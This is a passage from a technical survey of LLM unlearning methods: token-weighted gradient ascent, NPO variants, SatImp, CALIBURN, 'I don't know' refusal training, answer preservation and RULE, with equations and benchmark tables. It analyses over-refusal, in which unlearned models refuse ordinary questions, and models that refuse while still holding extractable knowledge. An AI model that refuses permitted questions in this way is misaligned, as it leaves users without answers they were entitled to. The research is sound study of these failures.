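As $u$ goes to minus infinity, the loss approaches a floor if the total area under $w$ is finite, and falls without limit otherwise. The area is infinite for the constant weight of gradient ascent and for the weight $1/(1+|u|)$ from the earlier example. It is finite for a weight that shrinks like $1/u^2$ and for an exponential weight, which shrinks much faster.

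Wang and colleagues proposed weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each token's gradient by $p^\alpha$, where $p = e^u$ is the token's probability. The integral of $e^{\alpha u}$ is $e^{\alpha u}/\alpha$, so the method minimizes $p^\alpha/\alpha$, which cannot fall below zero. With $\alpha = 1$, the loss is the token's probability. If one unweighted gradient-ascent step lowers $u$ by a constant $c$, as in the earlier calculation for NPO, then after $t$ weighted steps $u$ has fallen by about $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+\alpha c t)$. The drift is logarithmic, as under NPO, but each token slows down separately and the loss needs no reference model.

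Code for these methods usually computes $w \log p$ and treats $w$ as a constant. If the gradient also flows through $w$, the derivative becomes $p^\alpha(1+\alpha \log p)$, which is negative when $p$ is below $e^{-1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 5$, training would then raise the probability of every token below 0.82. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by computing the weights from a copy of the model through which no gradient flows.

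### The gradient effect

Wang and colleagues wanted to know what an unlearning step does to data outside its own loss. Let $R(D;\theta)$ be the model's ordinary training loss on a dataset $D$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the unlearning loss. For a small learning rate $\eta$,

$$R(D;\,\theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}) - R(D;\,\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla R(D;\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

They call the dot product on the right the *gradient effect*. When it is negative, the step makes the model worse on $D$. A good unlearning loss should have a strongly negative gradient effect on the forget set and a nonnegative one on all other data.

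For gradient ascent, $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ is the negative of the ordinary gradient on the forget set. Its effect on the forget set is therefore always negative, and it harms other data to the extent that their gradient points the same way as the forget set's ordinary gradient. The approximation assumes small steps of plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, so the gradient effect indicates the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

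Wang and colleagues tracked the effect over about 60 steps of TOFU's 5% task with Llama-2-7B. Under gradient ascent, the effect on the forget set fell from near zero to about −350,000, mostly between steps 20 and 40, and the effect on other data fell along a similar curve. Before step 20, the forgetting could still exceed the damage to other data. The first third of the layers had the largest effects.

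They conclude that gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens the model has already forgotten, because the factor $1/p$ in its gradient passed $10^{17}$ around step 30. This is true, but the effect is milder than that factor suggests, because the gradient on a token's logit is only $1-p$, which is 0.05 for a token with probability 0.95 and 0.99 for one with probability 0.01. Weighted gradient ascent with $\alpha = 1$ changes these values to 0.048 and 0.010, so the token the model still knows gets the larger push.

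For NPO, each example's adaptive weight was compared with the effect that gradient ascent would have on that example. Large weights tended to fall on examples that would do little harm to other data. These examples contributed little to forgetting, so NPO protected the model but weakened unlearning. Some weights were also wrong. With $\beta = 1$, for instance, some of the most harmful examples had weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

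This pattern likely arises because a high adaptive weight marks an answer the model still knows well. The weight contains no information about other data, but confident predictions have small gradients under gradient ascent, and a small gradient has a small dot product with any other gradient, whether from the forget set or elsewhere. That would explain both the benefit and the drawback.

### Token-wise NPO

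Wang and colleagues then applied the NPO weight to individual tokens. If $p_k$ is the current probability of token $k$ and $q_k$ its probability under the reference model, the weight is

$$w_k = \frac{2p_k^\beta}{p_k^\beta + q_k^\beta}.$$

The corresponding loss is the NPO loss computed for each token and summed. A token's log-ratio is much smaller than the whole answer's, so the method needs a larger $\beta$. In the experiments, $\beta$ was 4 or 5, compared with 0.5 for NPO.

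If the entire drop in probability for the sentence about Carmen Montenegro falls on "Historical Fiction", token-wise NPO lowers the weight only for those two words and keeps penalizing "predominantly writes in the genre of" at full strength. It therefore spreads the forgetting across the sentence instead of concentrating it on the fact.

The table gives extraction strengths for Llama-2-7B when unlearning includes a KL term to protect other data. Before unlearning, the scores were 0.83 on retain data and between 0.77 and 0.83 on forget data.

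| Task | Weighted gradient ascent, forget data | Token-wise NPO, forget data | Weighted gradient ascent, retain data | Token-wise NPO, retain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.45 |

Both methods are far more selective than ordinary NPO, which reduced the two scores about equally on the 10% task in the same setup. Weighted gradient ascent retained more than token-wise NPO on two of the three tasks here, and on all three with the smaller Phi-1.5. Wang and colleagues recommend weighted gradient ascent as the default, partly because it has only one setting to tune.

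Neither method matched the retrained model on the larger tasks. Both passed the forget-quality test on the 1% task with a p-value of 0.82, but on the 5% task token-wise NPO had a p-value of about $10^{-32}$, the same as before unlearning. Extraction strength was near zero, so token-wise NPO probably failed because the model now assigns the true answers a lower probability than a retrained model would. Wang and colleagues accept this mismatch because they aim for full removal.

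They also shaded the tokens of several answers by weight, and the tokens with large weights were often not the informative ones. In a sentence about an author who won "the illustrious Irwin Literary Prize", "his" had a fairly large weight, while pieces of "illustrious" and "Irwin" had small ones.

### Saturation and importance

Yang and colleagues distinguish two criteria for weighting tokens. *Saturation* gives more weight to tokens the model has not yet forgotten well enough, and *importance* gives more weight to tokens that carry the content to be forgotten.

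Their saturation weight is $p/(p+\tau)$ with $\tau = 1$, which falls as the token becomes less probable. For the importance weight, they labelled the tokens of TOFU by hand. Four team members reviewed each example, and a label stood if at least two agreed. They gave important tokens a fixed weight of 0.7 and all others 0.3.

On the 1% task with Llama-2-7B, their table reports extraction strengths on retain and forget data of 0.41 and 0.09 for importance weighting, 0.39 and 0.06 for saturation weighting, and 0.43 and 0.06 for the product of the two weights. Importance weighting therefore retains more in the table and saturation weighting forgets more, but they write the reverse in the text. This makes the comparison between the two unreliable, though in the table the product retained the most on both models they tried.

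Other tests gave clearer evidence on how finely the weights should vary. Weighting single tokens generally balanced forgetting and retention better than weighting groups of tokens, whole answers or batches. Smooth weights also worked better than training on only a chosen fraction of the tokens. Raising the exponent made the weights more uneven, which improved retention but weakened forgetting.

Yang and colleagues found that the labelled tokens tended to be among the least probable in each answer. Because labelling by hand is impractical for large datasets, they approximate importance by $(1-p)^\beta$, where $p$ is the token's probability. They approximate saturation by $p^\beta$, the weight used in weighted gradient ascent.

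Yang and colleagues also plotted the weights of NPO and SimNPO against token probabilities and found that both follow saturation. They present this as contradicting the view, which they attribute to Wang and colleagues, that NPO concentrates on key tokens. NPO's formula supports Yang and colleagues, because its weight rises with the current probability of the answer when the reference probability is fixed. The whole answer also shares one weight, so the weight cannot single out key tokens. With $\tau = 1$, Yang and colleagues' saturation weight is exactly half of the token-wise NPO weight for $\beta = 1$ and a reference probability of 1.

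However, the earlier analysis mainly concerned which examples do little harm to other data. That finding is compatible with saturation, because a model can remember an answer well even if lowering its probability does no harm. The shaded sentences already gave reason to doubt that the weights reflect meaning.

### SatImp

SatImp, the method that Yang and colleagues built from these results, multiplies the two approximations:

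$$w = p^{\beta_1}(1-p)^{\beta_2}.$$

The derivative of $\log w$ is $\beta_1/p - \beta_2/(1-p)$, which is zero at $p = \beta_1/(\beta_1+\beta_2)$. With the paper's settings, $\beta_1 = 5$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, the weight peaks at $p \approx 0.83$. Integrating the weight with respect to $\log p$ gives the loss $p^5/5 - p^6/6$, whose minimum is also zero. The table compares the weights at several probabilities, assuming a reference probability of 0.99 for token-wise NPO.

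| Token probability | Weighted gradient ascent, $\alpha = 5$ | Token-wise NPO, $\beta = 5$ | SatImp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |

SatImp gives little weight to tokens that the model predicts almost with certainty. Its weights never exceed 0.067, so a fair comparison also has to adjust the retain coefficient. The difference from weighted gradient ascent is smaller than the table suggests, because the gradient on a token's logit contains another factor of $1-p$. This gradient is largest at $p = 0.83$ for weighted gradient ascent with $\alpha = 5$ and at $p = 0.71$ for SatImp.

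In the TOFU experiments with Llama-2-7B and a retain loss, SatImp kept slightly more of the retain data than weighted gradient ascent but forgot slightly less of the forget data. Its extraction strengths on retain data were 0.80, 0.69 and 0.67 for the three tasks, compared with 0.76, 0.66 and 0.65 for weighted gradient ascent. On forget data, they were 0.058, 0.003 and 0.015, compared with 0.055, 0.0002 and 0.003. In this comparison, Yang and colleagues set the exponent of weighted gradient ascent to 2, whereas its inventors used 5 or 7.

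*CALIBURN*, by Yang and colleagues (a separate group from the one behind SatImp), reports a later rerun on Phi-1.5 that restored those larger exponents and gave a different ranking. Extraction strengths on forget data were 0.08, 0.20 and 0.07 for SatImp, and 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for weighted gradient ascent. Model utility was similar or slightly lower with SatImp.

On the WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge, the SatImp group obtained these accuracies, in percent.

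| | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.6 | 39.2 | 58.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 24.7 | 26.2 | 29.6 |
| SatImp | 24.7 | 24.6 | 32.0 |

The SatImp paper calls the method's unlearning here exceptional. But guessing yields 25% on the biology, cybersecurity and MMLU tests alike, so the model lost about four fifths of its advantage over guessing on MMLU. Chance-level accuracy on biology is weak evidence of targeted unlearning when the model has also lost most of its general knowledge. NPO preserved MMLU accuracy better but barely unlearned, and accuracy on the cybersecurity questions rose to 46%.

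### A self-calibrated weight

CALIBURN keeps the structure of token-wise NPO but replaces the reference model's probability with $1-p$, recomputed at every step and treated as a constant in the gradient. Before averaging over the answer's length, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\beta\,p^\beta}{p^\beta + (1-p)^\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, this weight is $p$, the same as in weighted gradient ascent with $\alpha = 1$. With a larger $\beta$, it approaches a step function. At $\beta = 4$, the weight is 4.0 for a probability of 0.9, 2.0 for 0.5, and 0.0006 for 0.1. CALIBURN therefore keeps penalizing a token strongly until its probability falls below 0.5, whereas weighted gradient ascent with $\alpha = 5$ has lost 97% of its weight by that point.

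Yang and colleagues tested the two ingredients by unlearning 132 question-answer pairs about Harry Potter with Llama-3.2-3B.

| | Knowledge of Harry Potter | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 40.0 | 60.5 |
| CALIBURN | 0.7 | 59.1 |
| With a fixed reference model | 21.2 | 60.2 |
| Without separate token weights | 35.0 | 60.3 |

Both changes matter at these settings. The two weaker versions also lost less on MMLU, so they may simply have stayed closer to the original model, and longer training might have narrowed the gap.

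CALIBURN's advantage over other token-level methods varies by task. On WMDP biology, using only forget data, it lowered accuracy from 64% to 28% and kept MMLU at 51%, while weighted gradient ascent and SatImp reduced MMLU to 23% and 26%. On cybersecurity, CALIBURN and SatImp were nearly equal, with accuracies of 29% and 30% and MMLU at 53% for each. RMU did better than both when it had retain data, with 27% accuracy on cybersecurity and 58% on MMLU. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, CALIBURN forgot about as much as weighted gradient ascent but had lower utility, at 0.42 to 0.49 compared with about 0.52.

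The same group checked which words became less probable in a test answer. "Snape" lost 90% of its probability under CALIBURN and less than 1% under NPO, while common words such as "on" and "in" lost less than 3% under CALIBURN. The weight cannot explain why "Snape" fell so much more than the common words, because the original model gave all three words a probability above 0.99. An update aimed at Harry Potter text may shift common words less because they appear in many more contexts.

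### Singling out the words that carry the fact

Koh and colleagues tested whether these weights are larger on informative words. Using the hand labels for TOFU, they measured how often a randomly chosen informative token has a larger weight than a randomly chosen other token, where chance is 0.5. The importance weight $1-p$ scored 0.66, while weighted gradient ascent and token-wise NPO scored 0.5 or lower. Those two methods must therefore be more selective than NPO for some reason other than giving more weight to the facts.

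Koh and colleagues instead use the entropy of the next-token distribution and reach at least 0.72. Entropy can differ greatly between two tokens that both have a probability of 0.6. If the remaining 0.4 belongs to one alternative, the entropy is 0.67 nats, but if it is spread evenly over a thousand alternatives, the entropy is 3.4 nats. The idea is that many other names could usually have appeared in place of a given name, whereas few words can replace "the".

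Koh and colleagues rescale these weights so that they average 1 within each answer. Weight can shift between tokens, but the total on an answer does not shrink as the model forgets it, so the method lacks the declining weight that helps keep NPO stable.

A more direct approach is to mark the unwanted words before training. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. One is to ask a version of GPT-4 to mark the words. The other is to mask each word of the answer in turn and have DistilBERT, a small language model, guess it from the question and the rest of the answer. Words that DistilBERT guesses correctly count as general, and the rest as unwanted.

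Restricting NPO to the unwanted words was not enough. On TOFU's 5% task, ordinary NPO lowered utility from 0.76 to 0.11, and the restricted version still lost 74% of it. The general words became less probable too, although the loss no longer targeted them. Zhou and colleagues therefore added an ordinary training loss on the general words, which slowed the decline, and replaced the NPO term with

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta d}\big),$$

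where $d$ is the average change in the unwanted words' logits since the start. NPO can lower a word's probability by raising the logits of thousands of other words, and they wanted to avoid that distortion. The new loss has a gap of its own. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so lowering every logit equally would reduce the loss without any forgetting.

On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, the full method's forget quality was above 0.9 on all three tasks, and the model kept about 70% of its utility on the 10% task, measured at the pass with the best forget quality. The results on MUSE's news articles were mixed. With a retain loss, privacy leakage was −6, close to the ideal of zero, while NPO's was 110. But the score for knowledge of the forgotten articles fell only from 64 to 55, compared with 32 for the retrained model. Without a retain loss, the method completely destroyed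 the retained knowledge, as NPO did.

Later work has looked for ways to choose tokens without an outside model. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) selects a fixed share of the tokens in each example, or weights them smoothly, and applies this selection or weighting to gradient ascent, weighted gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. *Learning What to Forget* learns the weights during unlearning, using a small linear scorer that maps the model's internal state at each token to a weight between 0 and 1. Training alternates between the scorer and the model, with a penalty that keeps the average weight near a chosen budget.

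The criterion is conflict with the retain loss. For a token $i$ with forget loss $\ell_i$, the conflict is

$$\kappa_i = \min_\theta\big[R(\theta) - R^\ast + \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_{\min}\big],$$

where $R$ is now the retain loss, $R^\ast$ its lowest possible value, and $\ell_{\min}$ the floor of the forget loss. The conflict is small if some model can forget the token and still do nearly as well as possible on the retain set. The definition makes sense only for a forget loss with a floor, which rules out plain gradient ascent.

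*Learning What to Forget* proves that the jointly optimal token weights and model select exactly the fact-carrying tokens if the budget is right, those tokens can all be forgotten together with little conflict with the retain loss, and every other token conflicts more. Adding the learned weights to DPO, NPO and SimNPO improved each method's balance between forgetting and retention. However, training may not find this optimum, and fact-carrying tokens do not always conflict less than other tokens. For example, if the retain set contains a similar question about another author who writes historical fiction, making the model forget "Historical Fiction" for Montenegro may conflict with the retain loss as much as forgetting an ordinary phrase would.

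## What happens when a model is trained to answer "I don't know"?

Most of the methods described so far don't specify what the model should write instead of the old answer. *IDK fine-tuning* trains the model to write a refusal such as "I don't know", and *IDK-DPO* trains it to prefer such a refusal to the old answer.

Papers often confuse IDK fine-tuning with DPO, partly because of its name. Maini and colleagues introduced IDK fine-tuning with the TOFU benchmark and called it "Preference Optimization" because DPO had inspired it, although it contains no preference loss. They also tried the original DPO loss but found it "unstable and difficult to optimize". Later papers list their method as PO or IDK, and *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes it as a use of direct preference optimization. A poor result for "PO" is usually evidence about ordinary supervised training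 and provides little evidence about DPO.

### The two losses

IDK fine-tuning replaces each forget-set answer with a refusal $y_{\text{idk}}$, drawn from about a hundred variants, and adds a retain loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\,\in\,\text{forget set}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

In TOFU's version, both terms average over the tokens of an answer. The old answer does not appear in the forget term. It becomes less probable only because training makes the refusal more probable, and this directly affects the old answer only where the two diverge, normally at the first token. When asked about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the original model begins with "Carmen". Training raises the probability of "I" at that position, which lowers the probability of "Carmen". From the second token on, the model is learning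 what follows "I", where the words of the old answer were never likely. The forget term never involves the model's prediction after "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of".

IDK-DPO puts the refusal in the place of the preferred answer in the DPO loss and the forget-set answer $y$ in the place of the dispreferred one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK-DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_{\text{idk}}) - h_\theta(x,y)\,]\big)\Big].$$

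This loss does push the old answer down, over its whole length. Its gradient is

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_{\text{idk}}) - h_\theta(x,y)\,]\big).$$

The same weight $w$ multiplies both the push toward the refusal and the push away from the old answer. When the refusal has become much more likely than it was before unlearning, $w$ is small, so the push away from the old answer fades even if that answer is still likely. In NPO, the weight depends only on the old answer.

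### An illustration of refusing without forgetting

The numbers in this table are invented to show what the IDK-DPO loss allows. They describe one forget-set question, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the refusal | $e^{-30}$ | 0.95 |
| Probability of the old answer | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Probability of all other answers | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Old answer's share of the non-refusing answers | 90% | 90% |
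| Gradient weight $w$ | 0.5 | 0.04 |

The log-ratio of the refusal has risen by about 29.9 and that of the old answer has fallen by 3.0, so the gap is 32.9 and $w = \sigma(-3.29) \approx 0.04$. The refusal's rise accounts for nine tenths of the gap. Training has almost stopped, but when the model does not refuse, it gives the old answer exactly as often as before. At the same log-ratio of −3.0, the NPO weight would still be 0.85, down from 1 at the start.

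A model could reach this state by learning only to switch to the refusal at the first token. Anyone who then supplied the word "Carmen" would get the rest of the sentence as before, and since the sentence has ten tokens, its extraction strength would be 0.9. With a smaller $\beta$, training keeps lowering the probability of the original answer for longer ($w$ would still be 0.42 at $\beta = 0.01$), but it also keeps raising the probability of the refusal.

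Training does not have to take this route. The model uses mostly the same weights to produce different answers, so learning to refuse may disturb the old answer more than the loss requires.

### How much of the old answer remains

Wang and colleagues found that IDK fine-tuning removed nothing, as measured by extraction strength. On TOFU's 5% task with Llama-2-7B, extraction strength on forget data rose from 0.77 to 0.84, and from 0.41 to 0.49 when they tested rephrased versions of the answers. On retain data it fell from 0.83 to 0.56, so the model lost exact memory of authors it should have remembered. The paper reports the same two scores after unlearning, 0.84 and 0.56, for the 10% task, so one pair may be a copying error. Even so, extraction strength on forget data also rose on the 1% task and on all three tasks with the smaller Phi-1.5.

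The first-token switch explains how a model that refuses can still have a high extraction strength, but not why that strength would exceed its starting value. The gradient analysis by Wang and colleagues partly explains the increase. The refusal loss made the old answers less likely only during the early steps, and its later updates may even have helped the model relearn them.

In their study of reweighting, Yang and colleagues found that training a model to answer "I don't know" caused some forgetting, though far less than NPO did. These are their extraction strengths on forget data for Llama-2-7B, where every method included a retain loss.

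| Task | Before | IDK fine-tuning | IDK-DPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

Training explicitly against the old answer seems to help on the two smaller tasks and to make no difference on the largest. But it weakened retention on the 5% task, where extraction strength on retain data fell to 0.49 under IDK-DPO, compared with 0.67 under IDK fine-tuning and 0.58 under NPO. Neither refusal method came close to the retrained model on the larger tasks, where both had forget quality below $10^{-9}$.

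When Dorna and colleagues gave each method the same number of trials, IDK-DPO produced slightly more forgetting than NPO, while IDK fine-tuning produced very little. The weakness of IDK fine-tuning is therefore well established, but how weak IDK-DPO is depends more on the settings.

### Refusals to ordinary questions

The best-known fault of both methods is that the model starts to refuse questions it should answer. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested the two methods separately in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 5% task. "Overlap" is the share of the correct answer's words that the model's answer reproduces in order, and "probability" is the average probability of the correct answer's tokens.

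| Method | Overlap, forget data | Probability, forget data | Overlap, retain data | Probability, retain data | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDK fine-tuning, retain loss | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| IDK-DPO, retain loss | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| NPO, retain loss | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| IDK fine-tuning, answer preservation | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

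The first two models refused almost everything. Overlap was also close to zero on questions about real authors, and IDK fine-tuning scored zero on general facts, a set that includes a question about where the Eiffel Tower is. The utility of 0.00 reflects these refusals, but the score is harsh because Yuan and colleagues add three measures to TOFU's harmonic mean, and a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero.

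NPO shows the opposite pattern on forget data. Its answers still share many words with the correct ones, about as many as a retrained model's would, but the correct wording has become improbable. The refusal methods hide the answer completely, yet the average token in the correct answer keeps a probability of 0.5 to 0.6. That is lower than it would be if only the first token had switched, so these models changed more than the one in the invented example.

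Yuan and colleagues attribute the needless refusals to the similarity between TOFU's forget and retain questions. Both have the same form, so a model that learns to refuse one kind will tend to refuse the other. A retain loss is meant to prevent this, but it only protects the probability of the correct answer and has no term that lowers the probability of a refusal.

Averaging the loss over tokens probably weakens the retain term further. If a model would answer a retain question in forty tokens and the probability of the first one falls from nearly 1 to 0.05, the retain loss rises by $\log 20 / 40$, or only 0.075 nats per token. In an eight-token refusal, the first token counts for an eighth of the loss instead of a fortieth, so the forget term has five times as much influence on the token that determines whether the model refuses.

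Over-refusal on this scale is not inevitable. On the same task, Wang and colleagues report a utility of 0.65 for IDK fine-tuning, and Yang and colleagues report 0.55. A model that refused most ordinary questions could not score that high. Both groups used batches half the size of those used by Yuan and colleagues, and so made about twice as many updates. Maini and colleagues had earlier found that utility under IDK fine-tuning drops sharply and then recovers, while forget quality improves and then decays. The run by Yuan and colleagues may have ended near the low point in utility, but nobody has tested this. The same time course would also fit the finding that IDK fine-tuning removes knowledge only in its early steps, if the model first refuses everything, then learns to answer again and recovers some of the old answers along with the rest.

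Training small LoRA adapters instead of all the weights also prevented the collapse, with utilities of 0.75 for IDK fine-tuning and 0.70 for IDK-DPO. But the IDK fine-tuned model had hardly begun to refuse. Its forgetting score, which Yuan and colleagues define as one minus the average of five measures of remaining knowledge, was 0.26 with adapters, compared with 0.80 under full training.

### Answer preservation

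Their remedy replaces the retain loss with an *answer preservation* loss. For a retain question $x$ with its correct answer $y$ and a random refusal $y_{\text{idk}}$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AP}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{retain set}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This is a preference loss pointed the other way. On retain questions, the correct answer is preferred and the refusal dispreferred, and there is no reference model. The gradient raises the correct answer and lowers the refusal, both with the weight

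$$W_{\text{AP}} = \frac{1}{1 + \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x)\big)^{\beta}}.$$

With the paper's setting of $\beta = 0.1$, a correct answer with a log-probability of −0.4 and a refusal at −30 give a weight of 0.05, so the loss has little effect at first. If the refusal's probability rises to 0.95 and the correct answer's falls to 0.045, the weight becomes 0.58, so the correction is strongest on questions where the model has begun to over-refuse.

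IDK fine-tuning with answer preservation kept utility at about 0.75 on all three TOFU tasks. With the ordinary retain loss instead, utility was 0.67 on the 1% task, 0.00 on the 5% task and 0.06 on the 10% task. Answer preservation also works with IDK-DPO, which then had a utility of 0.72 on the 5% task but a lower forgetting score than IDK fine-tuning (0.55 compared with 0.75).

A second experiment used real people whom Llama-3-8B already knew well. The model was trained to stop answering questions about 20 of them, with 20 others as the retain set, and was then tested on a further 20. Utility on this last group was 0.61 before unlearning, 0.00 after IDK fine-tuning or IDK-DPO with a retain loss, and 0.53 with answer preservation. Answer preservation reduced the damage to general knowledge but did not eliminate it. On TriviaQA, a short-answer quiz, the score fell from 51% to 25% with IDK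 fine-tuning, 9% with IDK-DPO and 34% with answer preservation. MMLU fell only from 64% to 62% with all three methods. Because MMLU is multiple-choice, the model does not have to write its own answers, so the test can miss over-refusal almost entirely.

The remedy also depends on having enough retain data. When Yuan and colleagues unlearned TOFU in nine successive steps of 10%, utility fell to nearly zero by the end. The model still answered questions about the few remaining authors but had lost general knowledge. Adding unrelated instruction data to the shrinking retain set largely solved this.

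Answer preservation does nothing to remove the facts the model was meant to forget. The average token of the old answers kept a probability of 0.71, higher than with the ordinary retain loss. The model has become better at distinguishing questions it should answer from those it should refuse, which requires keeping the difference between them in its weights.

### The case for a refusal

For some purposes, training a model to answer "I don't know" is good enough, and better than NPO or even retraining. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify a retrained model's answers about forgotten TOFU authors, and it labeled 74% of them as hallucinations, meaning direct answers that contradict the facts. Asked about the parents of the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the retrained model misidentified her father, a civil engineer, as a makeup artist. If she were real, readers might believe and repeat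 this, and she might have to publish the facts to correct it. She also could not tell whether the error came from unlearning or from the model's ordinary unreliability.

When a model is trained to refuse, the developer knows in advance what it will write, users can read the answer, and the answer contains no false claim about anyone. Methods that only lower probabilities don't give the developer this control. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model unlearned with NPO answered a question about bacterial secretion systems with an endless string of the letter "n".

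A reliable refusal may be enough when people can reach a model only through a chat service and the developer only needs it not to answer. It is not enough when the law requires deletion or when others can download the weights. Maini and colleagues point out that if a model always abstains, its refusals don't show whether the information is still in it and open to extraction. A refusal about one person can also suggest that somebody asked for a deletion, since a retrained model would usually guess.

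Using a plausible invented answer instead, as Mekala and colleagues do, brings back the risk of false claims.

### Learning the boundary by reinforcement

Supervised training gives the model examples of refusing questions from the forget set and correctly answering questions from the retain set, but it never corrects needless refusals that the model itself produces. *RULE* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to correct them, and *Replay What Matters* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the method.

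RULE has two stages. The first is IDK fine-tuning on part of the forget set. The second adds a *boundary set* of questions that resemble the forget questions but deserve an answer, which the developer makes by replacing the person or subject to be forgotten with a neighbouring one. The model writes several answers to each question, and a formula scores them:

- For a forget question, a refusal earns half a point and the presence of a required keyword the other half.
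- For a boundary question, any answer that is not a refusal earns half a point, and enough overlap with the correct answer earns the other half.

A wrong answer to a boundary question therefore scores higher than a refusal. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then makes answers more likely if they scored above the average for their question and less likely otherwise. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its state after the first stage.

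On RWKU, a benchmark of questions about 200 celebrities, RULE used 12% of the forget data and boundary data equal in size to 8% of the retain data. Pang and colleagues report these scores for Llama-3-8B. Lower scores are better on forget questions, and higher scores are better on questions about neighbouring subjects.

| | Forget questions | Neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 87.6 |
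| NPO with a KL term | 45.4 | 77.6 |
| RULE, first stage only | 57.1 | 77.4 |
| RULE, both stages | 27.7 | 73.7 |
| RULE with replay | 24.2 | 74.1 |

The second stage made the model withhold far more of what it should withhold. Performance on neighbouring questions, already reduced, fell slightly further, so on this benchmark reinforcement did more to increase refusals than to help the model distinguish which questions to refuse.

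Pang and colleagues added replay. They noticed that the model soon gets full marks on many questions, which then contribute nothing to the gradient because it depends on differences in score within a group of answers. On other questions the model keeps scoring badly. In their experiment with the Harry Potter books, these persistent hard cases include how long Snape has taught at Hogwarts, which the model must refuse to answer, and the name of the dragon that Hagrid kept illegally, which it must answer. The difference comes from how the data were divided, and it is hard to see what general rule a model could learn from such a pair.

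The replay method stores groups of answers with a low average score early in training and trains on them again later, with weights that correct for how the model has changed since. If every answer in a group scored zero, replaying it teaches the model nothing because the scores don't differ, so the benefit must come from groups with an occasional success. On the books data, the retain score rose from 46.3 with RULE to 56.2 with replay, close to the original model's 55.2, while the score for knowledge of the forgotten content stayed at 1.4, down from 63.9 before unlearning. When the stored groups were chosen at random, the retain score was again 46.3, which is good evidence that choosing hard cases matters. Training took at most 11% longer.

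NPO with a KL term kept a higher retain score on the books, 67.3, but still scored 45.4 on the content it was meant to forget. The comparison favours RULE only if a refusal counts as forgetting. Pang and colleagues attribute the strong results of both versions to learning precise refusals instead of erasing knowledge. The method also needs another language model to write suitable boundary questions, which *RULE* lists as a limit on its use at scale. *ASRU* (2026) applies the same idea to models that take images as well as text, after finding that steering the model towards refusals led to unnecessary refusals on retain data.

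### Reasoning about what to refuse

Liao and colleagues try to draw the boundary with explanations. For each forget example, a reasoning model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek writes out why the request falls within the material to be withheld, followed by a polite refusal that offers help with something else. The model being unlearned then trains on both texts with the ordinary supervised loss. Because they doubt that new responses alone erase old knowledge, they add the gradient-difference loss with a weight $\alpha$:

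$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(\text{reasoning} \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x, \text{reasoning})\big] + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}}(\theta).$$

The method, called targeted reasoning unlearning, teaches a model why a question is off limits, in the hope that it will recognize similar questions, including rephrasings, and still answer unrelated ones.

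To test the effect of the explanations, one version of the model was trained on the refusals alone. A language model graded the outputs from 0 to 10 on how well the trained model refused the questions it should refuse, and separately on the quality of its answers to other questions.

| | Refusing, WMDP biology | Other answers, WMDP biology | Refusing, TOFU 5% | Other answers, TOFU 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
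| Full method | 7.0 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| Without reasoning | 9.0 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| Without gradient difference | 5.5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 5.3 |

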